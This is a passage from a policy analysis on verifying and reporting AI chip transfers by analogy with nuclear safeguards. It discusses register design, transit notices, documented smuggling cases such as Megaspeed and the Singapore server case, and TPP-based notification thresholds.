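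INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to combine areas at distinct sites, but only if this is consistent with its verification needs. It also says that the size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can draw up the balance, and that the IAEA should use physical barriers that help ensure nothing passes unmeasured.

For chips, these criteria suggest that the usual area should be a fenced campus. Deliveries pass through a few gates, where staff can scan serial numbers. Treating each building as a separate area would give more precise locations but require a report every time technicians moved a server between buildings.

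A campus can have too many chips to count at once. If inspectors count one building on Monday and the next on Thursday, the operator could move chips from the first to the second in between and have them counted twice. Inspectors could seal the first building until they finish, or check for serial numbers that appear in both counts. If neither is practical, each building should be its own area.

A site's boundary should depend on geography, not on which company owns the chips. Under the Additional Protocol, a nuclear site should generally be "a geographically coherent area", and it can include buildings that belong to different organizations. The IAEA recommends a site representative who collects information from all of them. A colocation data center could likewise be one area, with each customer listing its own chips and one representative sending in the combined list. This would help in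 Malaysia, where building operators may know little about their customers' machines.

Customers could still give the representative a false list, so inspectors would need access to their racks. INFCIRC/153 lets a government ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. A cloud customer might want a similar boundary around its racks, with inspectors counting what enters and leaves. To check the records, inspectors would still need some way to count the chips inside.

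Moves within an area would normally need no report to the authority. The operator should still record them, because an inspector who wants to check a particular chip has to find it among thousands. Euratom requires operators to keep a list of items and their locations as current as they can, and inspectors can ask the larger installations for an electronic copy. A data center could keep and provide such a list using the inventory software it uses to manage its servers.

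Some events inside an area should trigger a report even though nothing crosses the boundary. For instance, governments must tell the IAEA about plutonium that forms in reactor fuel. Data centers should likewise report chips that they destroy, or that pass to a new owner or tenant in the same building. The CNAS draft puts the duty to report on a chip's previous owner, which suits sales better than moves between two sites that one company owns.

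Small chip owners, such as a university laboratory with a dozen chips, have little need for their own accounts. A national authority could group them into one account, with a separate line for each address. Euratom similarly has a "Catch All" area for scattered holders of small amounts of nuclear material.

### Swapped boards, copied numbers and linked sites

At plants that handle only discrete items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the IAEA generally expects the material unaccounted for to be zero. Chips are discrete items too, so measurement error cannot explain a shortage at a data center. The data center must have either lost chips or made a mistake in its records.

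Mistakes in the register are likely when technicians repair servers. If they move a working board from one server to another, the total stays the same, but the register now links the board's chips to the wrong server. Nuclear plants have a similar problem when they exchange individual fuel pins between assemblies. The operator's reports to the IAEA then contain a "rebatching minus" entry for the old grouping and a "rebatching plus" entry for the new one, which together leave the inventory unchanged. A chip register could use similar paired entries. When a broken board goes back to the manufacturer and a new one replaces it, the register should instead show a shipment and a receipt, because the site now holds different chips.

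The register's designers should include these fields from the start, because large reporting systems are slow to change. The new Euratom reporting forms, for example, begin to apply on 16 October 2028, more than three years after the regulation took effect, according to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a page by Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI.

Two chip manufacturers might use the same serial number, so the register should record the manufacturer as well. For nuclear material, the IAEA wants batch names that do not repeat within an area and considers it useful for them to be unique across a country. It warns against using a shipping container's number as a batch name, because another plant may later use the same container and report the same name.

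If somebody copies a serial number and two data centers report it, software can find the duplicate. But it would find none if the copy were on a dummy, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, and the real chip ran somewhere undeclared. A chip without a readable number should count as unregistered until its owner proves where it came from.

Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that stocks of uranium have to be moved to be combined. But two data centers with a fast enough network link can work on the same AI model without moving any chips. In the example, the register would accurately show the separate stocks at A and B, which total 16,875 chips, but not whether the company was using them as one cluster.

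A chip agreement could require companies to give notice before they link two data centers for joint computing, since reporting more transfers would not reveal these links. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the design information that operators provide about their plants. Under the Euratom regulation, an operator must declare significant changes to an installation's purpose, type or layout as soon as it decides on them, and at least 20 days before the work starts. Inspectors might be able to see new cables and network equipment, but they would need other evidence to learn how a company uses an existing link.

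### When a domestic move deserves advance notice

The NRC requires advance notice when nuclear material leaves the monitored system for a US site outside the list of eligible facilities. It exempts only samples of less than 0.01 effective kilogram each (10 grams for plutonium). This makes the domestic rule stricter than the export rule. A company could make a single shipment of half an effective kilogram to Japan without advance notice, but would have to give notice of the same shipment to an unlisted site in Ohio.

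Euratom has no general notice requirement for shipments of nuclear material between Germany and Italy, even though they cross a border. But a German company sending more than one effective kilogram to France must notify the European Commission at least eight working days before packing. France is the only member state with nuclear weapons, and special safeguards procedures apply there because some sites may also serve its defence needs. The Commission can also require notice of shipments and receipts in the rules it writes for an individual installation, and those rules could cover domestic moves.

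A government may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the government must tell the agency about the activity and make an arrangement with it that states, as far as possible, how long safeguards will not apply. The government must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

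A chip agreement could make the same distinction. The transfer from A to B would need only reports afterwards, however far apart the sites are, because inspectors can count the chips at either one. If A wanted to send 2,000 chips to an unmonitored warehouse, even one across the street, it should give notice while inspectors could still check the serial numbers and ask why the chips were leaving.

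Governments will probably want some chips for classified military work. Following the nuclear model, a government could announce that 5,000 chips were leaving a monitored site for military use, and then keep reporting how many it held without saying what they were used for. Other governments would have to decide whether to trust a total that no inspector could check. An unverified total would be much harder to accept if the agreement was meant to limit military AI.

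Repairs need a different solution, because a data center may send out broken boards every week, and giving notice of each one would create a lot of paperwork for hardware that may not work. Repair depots could instead become monitored areas with their own accounts, and operators could destroy boards that are beyond repair before a scrap dealer collects them.

Moves just before a count can also hide a shortage, even between monitored sites. Suppose B is 500 chips short and borrows 500 from A the day before inspectors arrive. The inspectors find serial numbers that the register lists at A, but B can say that the report of the transfer is not due for weeks. The agreement could remove this excuse by requiring operators to report all recent moves before a count begins. Everyone would know the deadline if the agreement also followed Euratom, whose operators send the Commission their plans for a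 physical count at least 40 days ahead.

If inspectors made unannounced visits, operators would need to report each move on the day it happens. The IAEA can already agree with a government to receive information about nuclear transfers sooner, and it can use that information to schedule randomized inspections at short notice.

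## Who must report when a shipment passes through a third country?

If the ship carrying South Korean reactor fuel to the UAE stops in Singapore, Singapore does not have to report the shipment. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, a state does not become responsible for nuclear material merely because it crosses the state's territory or waters, or travels under its flag or in its aircraft. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 30-day notice requirement likewise binds only the sending and receiving governments.

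A third report, from the transit country, would add little for reactor fuel and nerve agents. They are shipped rarely, between plants and laboratories that their governments already know, and the most dangerous nuclear material travels under guard. One government is responsible for the fuel at every point of the journey and must tell the IAEA if a delay suggests a loss, so a report from a country where the ship stops overnight would only repeat information the agency already has.

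The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, requires advance notice to transit states for some nuclear shipments. The government responsible for a shipment's security must notify the states whose land or ports it will pass through. The notice is meant to prevent theft and goes to those states rather than to the IAEA.

All of this works only if the destination on the notice is the real one.

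### Centrifuge parts in Dubai, and Resolution 1540

In the early 2000s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, among others. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made some of the parts and shipped them to Dubai. The company later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. From Dubai the parts continued towards Libya on a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*. American and British intelligence agencies knew about the cargo, and in October 2003 the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers.

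Notification rules played no part in this case because the parts were equipment, which INFCIRC/153 does not cover. A rule that did cover them would probably have failed. Malaysia would have reported a shipment to Dubai, the buyer there could have confirmed its arrival, and the two reports would have matched. But the only parties required to report the onward shipment to Libya would have been a trader in Khan's network and the Libyan government, which was hiding a weapons programme.

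The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, six months after the seizure. The resolution requires every UN member to keep effective controls over goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including their export, transit, transshipment and re-export. States must also control the financing and transport of such trade, check end users and punish violations.

That was a change for trading hubs, which now had to control cargo that was only passing through. Resolution 1540 requires states to have laws for this, but it doesn't require them to report shipments. Governments tell a Security Council committee what controls they have adopted, and nobody has to tell it when a crate of centrifuge parts changes ships. Such laws would have let officials in Dubai stop Khan's cargo, but only if they knew what was in it. The laws also took time to pass. Malaysia's Strategic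 Trade Act, which now carries its notice rule for AI chips, dates from 2010, six years after the resolution.

The resolution's subject is weapons of mass destruction, so an agreement on AI chips would need a transit clause of its own.

### How smugglers divert AI chips

Chip smuggling also depends on a plausible buyer in a third country. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), the CNAS paper that contains the draft transfer regulation, collects what journalists learned from chip sellers in China. Most of the sellers worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. Some relabelled their shipments as tea or toys.

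A shell company can tell a server maker that it will use the machines itself and then pass them on. A distributor can resell stock without checking its buyers closely. A cloud company makes a better front than either because it has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips and somewhere to install them. It may also keep the chips and rent them to a customer who could not lawfully buy them, so there is no second shipment to detect.

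Re-export also gets chips to other destinations. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Any notice of the first leg would have listed an Indian importer as the receiver.

Relabelling is the hardest of these methods for a transit state to deal with, because a customs officer who reads "tea" on a cargo list has no reason to check a register of chips.

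### How many chips?

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases, and they warn against reading the figure as a total of confirmed cases.

Some of the evidence came from press reports of individual orders, such as one for $120 million of servers containing 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 processors in listings for servers and 400 in listings for single cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data "patchy and likely unreliable", partly because several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

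In one passage, the paper concludes that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, a stronger claim than its own model supports, since the model's range starts at 10,000. This uncertainty also affects the figure policymakers care about, which is the share of the training computing power China acquired in 2024 that came from smuggled chips. That share is estimated at between 1% and 40%, with a median of 10%.

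These figures are for 2024. Later public evidence comes mostly from criminal cases, where the amount smuggled is more often reported in dollars than in number of chips. US officials said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

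In the alleged Super Micro dummy-server scheme, prosecutors say the defendants sent about $2.5 billion of servers with H200 and B200 chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. At the $50,000 per chip implied by the H100 order, that would buy 50,000 chips. The newer chips probably cost more, so the real number may be lower, but a single case of that size would still make the bottom of the 2024 range look too low for later years. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia or Super Micro.

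### The Singapore server case

In February 2025, acting on an anonymous tip-off, Singapore's police raided 22 locations and charged three men with fraud. The following week, the home affairs minister said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He could not say whether the servers had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he told reporters, adding that Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for help.

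The charges concern what the buyers told their suppliers. Two of the men allegedly promised that only the authorized end users would receive the servers, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By July 2026 the case had grown to four people and four companies. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that officers of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user.

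In November 2026 prosecutors also charged an executive of two firms that had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. If each server held eight chips, the firms bought about 7,300 chips, or a twentieth of the median estimate for 2024. The charges are unproven and do not depend on whether any server reached China.

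Notices from both the seller and the buyer would not have exposed the alleged fraud at the first sale, because the alleged lie was about what would happen to the servers after delivery. Dell would have named an Aperia company as the recipient, and that company could have truthfully confirmed that the servers had arrived.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products and placed them in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. When a BIS official visited its Malaysian data center in September 2024, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, according to people familiar with the visit. Officials worried that the company would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They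 also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

Two years later, nobody has published such evidence. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* describes a Reuters review of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware. The documents do not show that any of the hardware reached China, or who used the computing power. Some of the largest contracts involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems at about $3.5 million each, so a system was probably a full rack of chips rather than a single server.

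The governments involved have reached different points:

- **Singapore** found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the suspected false declarations, but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.
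- **Malaysia** is examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported chips. The prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left the country, as Tom's Hardware reports.
- **The United States** has opened a criminal investigation, but the joint statement that disclosed it announced no charges against the company.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Alibaba calls the blacklisting of Apex "erroneous" and denies that Apex has diverted any chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

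Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of smuggling in the Megaspeed case. It also says that it is cooperating with congressional investigations and strictly follows the government's lists of prohibited customers, in a statement carried by HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*. When reporters asked in early 2025 why so much of its revenue came from Singapore, Nvidia answered that its filings show where it sends the bill, not where it ships the goods (Malay Mail, *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns*, 2025). Singapore's government agrees with that explanation, so the gap between revenue and deliveries is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

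Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Business Today. But ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American press reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million of semiconductors for delivery to Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If both accounts are right, the chips presumably came through other sellers or from earlier orders. A chipmaker that refuses to supply a customer may not know that its distributors are still supplying that customer.

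### One route with five handovers

A hypothetical shipment shows where notice from the sender and receiver stops working. A chipmaker sells 1,000 chips to an assembler in Taiwan, which builds them into 125 servers. A distributor in Singapore buys the servers and sells them to a company in Malaysia. That company sends them to a trader in Hong Kong, who trucks them to mainland China. Every government on the route has joined the agreement, and only the Malaysian company and the Hong Kong trader are dishonest from the start.

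| Handover | Who reports it? | What the register gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maker to assembler | Both | Nothing, if the assembler links each chip to its server |
| Assembler to distributor | Both | The location, if the servers go straight to Malaysia and the notice gives only the distributor's address |
| Distributor to Malaysian buyer | Both, and the delivery is real | Nothing yet, though the buyer's stated purpose is false |
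| Malaysian buyer to Hong Kong trader | Neither | The whole transfer |
| Hong Kong to the mainland | Neither, and a rule on transfers between states might not apply | The whole transfer |

After the third handover, the register lists 1,000 chips in Malaysia and will continue to until somebody visits. The fifth handover involves a dishonest trader and also raises a legal problem. Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory, so an agreement that defined transfers by national borders would treat the truck shipment as domestic.

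Several honest parties see the fourth handover: the freight company, the airline or shipping line, and customs officers at both ends. The older rules don't require any of them to report it, because none of them is a sender or a receiver.

### Closing the gap

Under the simplest transit duty, carriers would have to show a notified shipment's reference number whenever they declared AI chips at a port or airport, even for cargo that only changed planes. An officer could look up the number in seconds and hold any chips that lacked one. Most shipments would need no inspection. This check would miss a server labelled as tea, so customs would also need to open some containers at random and act on tips such as the one in Singapore.

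Notices should name every company that will hold the chips on the way, including the distributor, the freight company and any warehouse, and should give both the shipping and billing addresses. Otherwise, the register will list chips billed to a company in Singapore as being there even if they were shipped elsewhere. With all the names in one database, an analyst could notice that a company founded last spring is the buyer in nine unrelated deals. The notice might also name lenders. According to CNA, Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, could have gained a claim on chips in Malaysia without anybody moving them.

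Someone must also confirm that the shipment arrived, and much sooner than the three months INFCIRC/153 allows when nuclear material leaves safeguards. In 2024, smuggled chips reached Chinese buyers within weeks of an order, according to reports that Grunewald and Fist collected.

Even a prompt confirmation of delivery can be worthless, because chips still in their boxes can be shipped onward the next day, as the boxes in Megaspeed's data center suggest. A better rule would also require the recipient to show, within a month or two, that the chips were running at the declared site. A company that wanted to forward them would then have to install them first or explain the delay.

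Free zones need their own rule. These are areas, often beside a port, where traders can store, repack and re-export goods without formally importing them. Under a loosely worded agreement, a trader could claim that chips in a free-zone warehouse were still in transit, however long they stayed. Drafters could prevent this by counting entry into a free zone as an arrival. The warehouse operator would then have to report the chips it held and give notice before they left.

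### What trading hubs object to

The hubs' main objection is that they would be enforcing another country's rules. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around those controls. Malaysia's trade ministry has likewise described itself as neutral on unilateral sanctions, according to Newswav's *Miti*.

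Singapore's government objects to enforcing rules that another country wrote alone and can change alone, as the United States did with its new licence duty for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. A treaty would largely answer this objection if Singapore helped to negotiate the transit clause. Its own law on strategic goods already follows multilateral controls, including those of the Security Council, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Singapore would have the same objection to an agreement between only the United States and China.

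The burden on transit hubs is harder to judge. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports that Singapore's re-exports of integrated circuits rose 73.1% in the year to October 2026. Most of these are ordinary chips that no agreement on AI would cover, but customs would have to distinguish them from the chips it did cover. Hubs also compete on speed. If Singapore held cargo for a day to check it and a rival port did not, some traders would switch ports, starting with the dishonest ones. The duty would therefore have to start in all the main hubs at about the same time.

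Wong thought Singapore could manage the American license rule's effect on its transshipment trade. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies use, though he considered those well under control. "We know exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself," he said, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A government in this position might accept a light reporting duty on cargo passing through in exchange for a reliable supply of chips for its own data centers.

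Hubs also complain, with good reason, that other countries expect them to police shipments without giving them the information they need. Singapore first asked for American help with the server case in March 2025. In November 2026 its home affairs ministry said that Super Micro had offered "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI had produced little. The United States had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, so it could hardly follow the servers itself.

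A workable bargain would keep the INFCIRC/153 terms that hubs like, so a transit state would not have to account for chips that merely crossed its territory, and the exporting state would stay responsible until the recipient confirmed their arrival. The transit state would check reference numbers, hold unregistered chips and answer questions from the authority within a few days. In return, it could see the notice for every shipment due to pass through its ports, including the final destination, which is information Singapore has spent more than a year and a half seeking from Washington and Kuala Lumpur.

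## How large must a transfer be before it is notified?

A dishonest sender can often avoid a notice requirement by sending less at a time, so the requirement's effectiveness depends on the minimum quantity and on how the authority adds up small shipments. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no minimum for Schedule 1 chemicals. Nuclear transfers require notice above one effective kilogram, and quantities under chip rules are measured either in items or in total processing performance (TPP).

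Because there is no minimum quantity, a sender cannot avoid notification by splitting a shipment. The only concession is a shorter notice period for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin. The supplier that sold saxitoxin in units of 360 micrograms could send 13 units at a time under this limit, as often as its customers ordered. The Convention has no rule for adding these shipments together, but it hardly needs one, because both governments still report each shipment and the OPCW can add up the amounts.

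Requiring notice of every transfer is practical when there are a few dozen a year. Nuclear material moves far more often, so INFCIRC/153 requires advance notice only for larger shipments. Its threshold must use a measure of size that works for both plutonium and natural uranium.

### What one effective kilogram is

The effective kilogram weights nuclear material by type and enrichment, which is the share of the uranium made up of the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction (mainly uranium-235). Under the IAEA's definition, a kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more:

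effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

Less enriched uranium and thorium have fixed multipliers. The last column of the table is the weight multiplied by the enrichment once.

| Material | Multiplier | Weight equal to one effective kilogram | Uranium-235 in that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg | None |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.9² = 0.81 | About 1.2 kg | 1.1 kg |
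| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.2² = 0.04 | 25 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4.5%, typical of reactor fuel | 0.045² = 0.002025 | About 494 kg | 22 kg |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes | 71 kg |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes | Up to 100 kg |
| Thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes | None |

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) bases its two thresholds for trade for non-nuclear purposes on the same unit, as 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium each equal one effective kilogram.

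Without such a weighting, any single threshold would be wrong for most materials. If governments had to announce every shipment above 25 kilograms, a plant could export without notice 24 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for three bombs. But its government would have to announce a shipment of 26 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains less than 200 grams of uranium-235.

The formula multiplies by enrichment twice, once to account for how much uranium-235 a shipment contains and again to discount material that needs more enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. One effective kilogram of natural uranium therefore contains more than 60 times as much uranium-235 as one effective kilogram of 90% enriched uranium.

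The exact weights are a policy choice, and INFCIRC/153 uses different ones elsewhere. A government can ask the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards up to a weighted total of one kilogram, using a formula that counts uranium below 20% enrichment five times as heavily as the notification formula does. The limit for uranium enriched to 4.5% is therefore about 99 kilograms instead of 494.

Effective kilograms also determine how much inspection a plant may receive. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, other than reactors and sealed stores, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450 inspector-days, whichever is greater. E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with four times as much material could receive up to twice as many.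 An agreement on AI chips could likewise use TPP as the unit for both notices and inspections.

### Adding up small shipments

Suppose a plant sells 75 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, which is three effective kilograms. If it ships the uranium in four lots of 18.75 kilograms, each lot is 0.75 effective kilograms, below the threshold of one. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires notice if shipments to the same state within three months total more than one effective kilogram. The same rule applies to imports from a single state.

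This sum is hard to combine with advance notice, because the plant's total passes the threshold only with the second lot, after the first has gone. The US rule addresses this by requiring a company that "anticipates" two or more shipments to the same country within 90 days, together exceeding one effective kilogram, to notify the NRC of each one, including the first. A company could still claim that it had not expected the second order, and the NRC would need the company's contracts or correspondence to prove otherwise.

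The Additional Protocol avoids this difficulty because governments add up each year's small shipments of uranium for non-nuclear uses after the year ends and report them by 15 May.

An exporter can still stay under the three-month limit by splitting up a transfer. It could send 0.99 kilograms of plutonium to the same country slightly more than three months apart, and nine shipments over about two years would total 8.9 kilograms, more than enough for a bomb. If it sent one shipment to each of nine countries, it could transfer the same amount in a week.

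Several exporters can achieve the same result. The NRC's rule applies to each company separately, so two American companies could each send 0.6 kilograms of plutonium to the same country without giving notice. The rule for domestic shipments also has a gap, because it limits the size of each exempt sample but not the number of samples. A hundred samples of 9.9 grams would contain nearly a kilogram of plutonium.

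In the nuclear system, these tricks avoid only the advance notice, because the shipments still appear in the accounting reports. If a chip agreement exempted small transfers from all reporting, splitting a large transfer into small ones would hide the chips completely.

### Whose shipments to count together

Suppose an agreement requires notice of transfers totaling more than 12 million TPP in any three months. A buyer who wants 1,200 H100s, about 19 million TPP, without attracting attention could place two orders of 600, each about 9.5 million TPP. Whether those orders require notice depends on how the agreement groups shipments.

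| Shipments counted together | Existing or proposed example | How the buyer could avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| From one country to another | Nuclear export notice | Use two exporting countries or two importing countries |
| From one seller | Apparently the CNAS draft | Buy from two sellers |
| Into one country, from anywhere | Additional Protocol's rule for uranium imports | Send the orders to two countries |
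| To one customer | The yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule | Buy through two companies |
| To all companies with the same owner | No notice rule yet, though US licence rules look at ownership | Conceal who owns the companies |

The Additional Protocol totals a country's uranium exports separately for each destination state, but it totals imports across all sources. Splitting orders among several supplier countries therefore does not help a buyer stay below the import threshold.

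Grouping by owner would be the hardest to evade, but it requires the most information. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, data centers are expected to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in China and other embargoed countries. BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to The National Law Review. A shell company with a paid local director could still pass such a check.

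The November rule also applies its threshold to a single data center or to several together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including over digital links. This is useful because chips can work together without being in the same building. But an operator could provide 11 million TPP to Chinese customers from each of two unconnected sites and apparently stay below the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. It expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important issues in the public comments on the rule.

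An authority could calculate all five totals in the table and investigate any that looked suspicious, but it would need records of the small transfers as well as the large ones.

### Chip thresholds in hardware

BIS uses 12 million TPP as a threshold for licences, and the same figure could be used for notices. The National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, are enough to exceed it. So are 574 of AMD's MI325X chips. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 chips, and five GB200 racks or four of the newer GB300 racks would exceed the threshold. Three GB300 racks, with 216 chips, total about 11.7 million TPP, which is just below it.

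The CNAS draft by Grunewald and Fist counts items instead of TPP. It would require a report when more than 100 items in export category 4A090 change location or owner in any three months, if the change involves a foreign place or company. The same number of items can represent very different amounts of TPP, although counting items seems simpler. The category covers complete computers as well as the assemblies inside them, so on a literal reading a server with eight chips is one item. One hundred such servers contain 800 H100s and come to 12.7 million TPP, whereas 100 single-chip cards come to 1.6 million. Loose chips are in a separate category, 3A090, which the draft does not mention.

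The draft also leaves open how to count repeated moves. It defines a location change as any movement from one address to another. If a company in Singapore sends 60 cards to a repair depot in Malaysia and gets them back within three months, it has made 120 location changes with 60 cards. A seller can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold until it knows which number counts.

### Would 100 items catch a smuggler?

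In the same paper, Grunewald and Fist model how smugglers supplied China in 2024. They assume that each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 controlled chips a month, which is 51 to 3,000 in three months. If each chip counts as one item, a vendor selling 33 a month stays below the threshold, with 99 in three months, while one selling 34 exceeds it.

The bottom of the range is close to the average sales suggested by press reports, about 200 chips per vendor a year, or 17 a month. But Grunewald and Fist expect a few vendors to sell many more, since journalists reported some single orders of 2,000 chips or more.

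The paper estimates that there are around 70 vendors, with a plausible range of 38 to 150. If all 70 sold 33 chips a month, they would sell about 27,700 a year without any of them crossing the threshold. That is a fifth of the paper's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips. If the vendors had split all 140,000 equally, each would have sold about 167 a month, five times the limit. On these numbers, the threshold would miss the smallest vendors but cover most of the trade.

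If an eight-chip server counts as one item, however, a vendor could sell 33 servers, or 264 chips, a month and stay below the threshold. The average vendor in this calculation sells 167 chips a month, so it would also stay below. The draft should therefore count the chips inside each server.

The vendors in the model sell inside China, but the reports would come from whoever owned the chips before they crossed the border. Chinese vendors usually buy from several distributors, so each distributor may ship a vendor fewer chips than the vendor sells. A large distributor would still have to report even a small order, because its other foreign sales would put it over 100 items. However, a shell company that bought 90 chips from that distributor and forwarded them to China would be below the threshold. It would need an export licence but would not have to report the shipment.

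Grunewald and Fist also model cloud companies that act as fronts and order between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year. Orders that large would exceed either threshold, and splitting them into lots of 100 would take at least 100 separate sales. The size of the threshold matters mainly for shell companies, which Grunewald and Fist consider the more likely route. They estimate a 95% chance that smugglers used shell companies in 2024 and a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes.

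### Why fixed thresholds age

Nvidia's newest chips affect both kinds of threshold. Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 35,000 trillion four-bit operations per second for training. That is 3.5 times the previous generation's rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Multiplying Rubin's rate by the bit length, four, gives a TPP of 140,000.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Total TPP of 100 chips |
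|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | 1.6 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 3.6 million |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 5.4 million |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 14 million |

As chips become more powerful, a threshold of 12 million TPP covers orders of fewer and fewer chips, while a threshold of 100 chips exempts more and more computing power. The 100-chip threshold is stricter for H100s, but the TPP threshold is stricter for Rubin chips.

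Even the Rubin figure is open to dispute. NVIDIA also lists 50,000 trillion four-bit operations per second for inference (running a finished model). At that rate, each chip's TPP would be 200,000, and one rack of 72 chips would exceed the threshold with 14.4 million. At the training rate, the same rack comes to 10.1 million and stays below the threshold. An agreement would have to specify which figure manufacturers must use.

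TPP is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A Rubin chip has almost nine times the TPP of an H100, but by NVIDIA's figures it is only about four times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so a developer who trains a model with 16-bit arithmetic would get less than half the benefit that TPP suggests. The effective kilogram is a rough measure too, but a kilogram of plutonium is no more useful in a bomb today than when governments agreed on the unit.

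Thresholds based on electricity also become outdated, because each improvement in efficiency lets a site below the threshold do more computing. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to The National Law Review. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, so 10 megawatts would power about 4,000. Their combined TPP is 560 million, almost 47 times the threshold in the November rule.

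For an agreement that limits computing power, TPP is the best of these units. If 86 Rubin chips can replace 758 H100s, the two orders deserve the same attention. But the right TPP threshold will still change over time. As ordinary users buy faster chips, a university may cross the threshold just by replacing its old servers, which is a reason to raise it. There is also reason to lower it if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

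Governments could review the threshold every year, on the advice of a technical committee, without reopening the treaty. They should also decide what happens if they cannot agree, because if the old threshold stays in force, a government that likes it can block every change.

### How many chips does a forbidden training run need?

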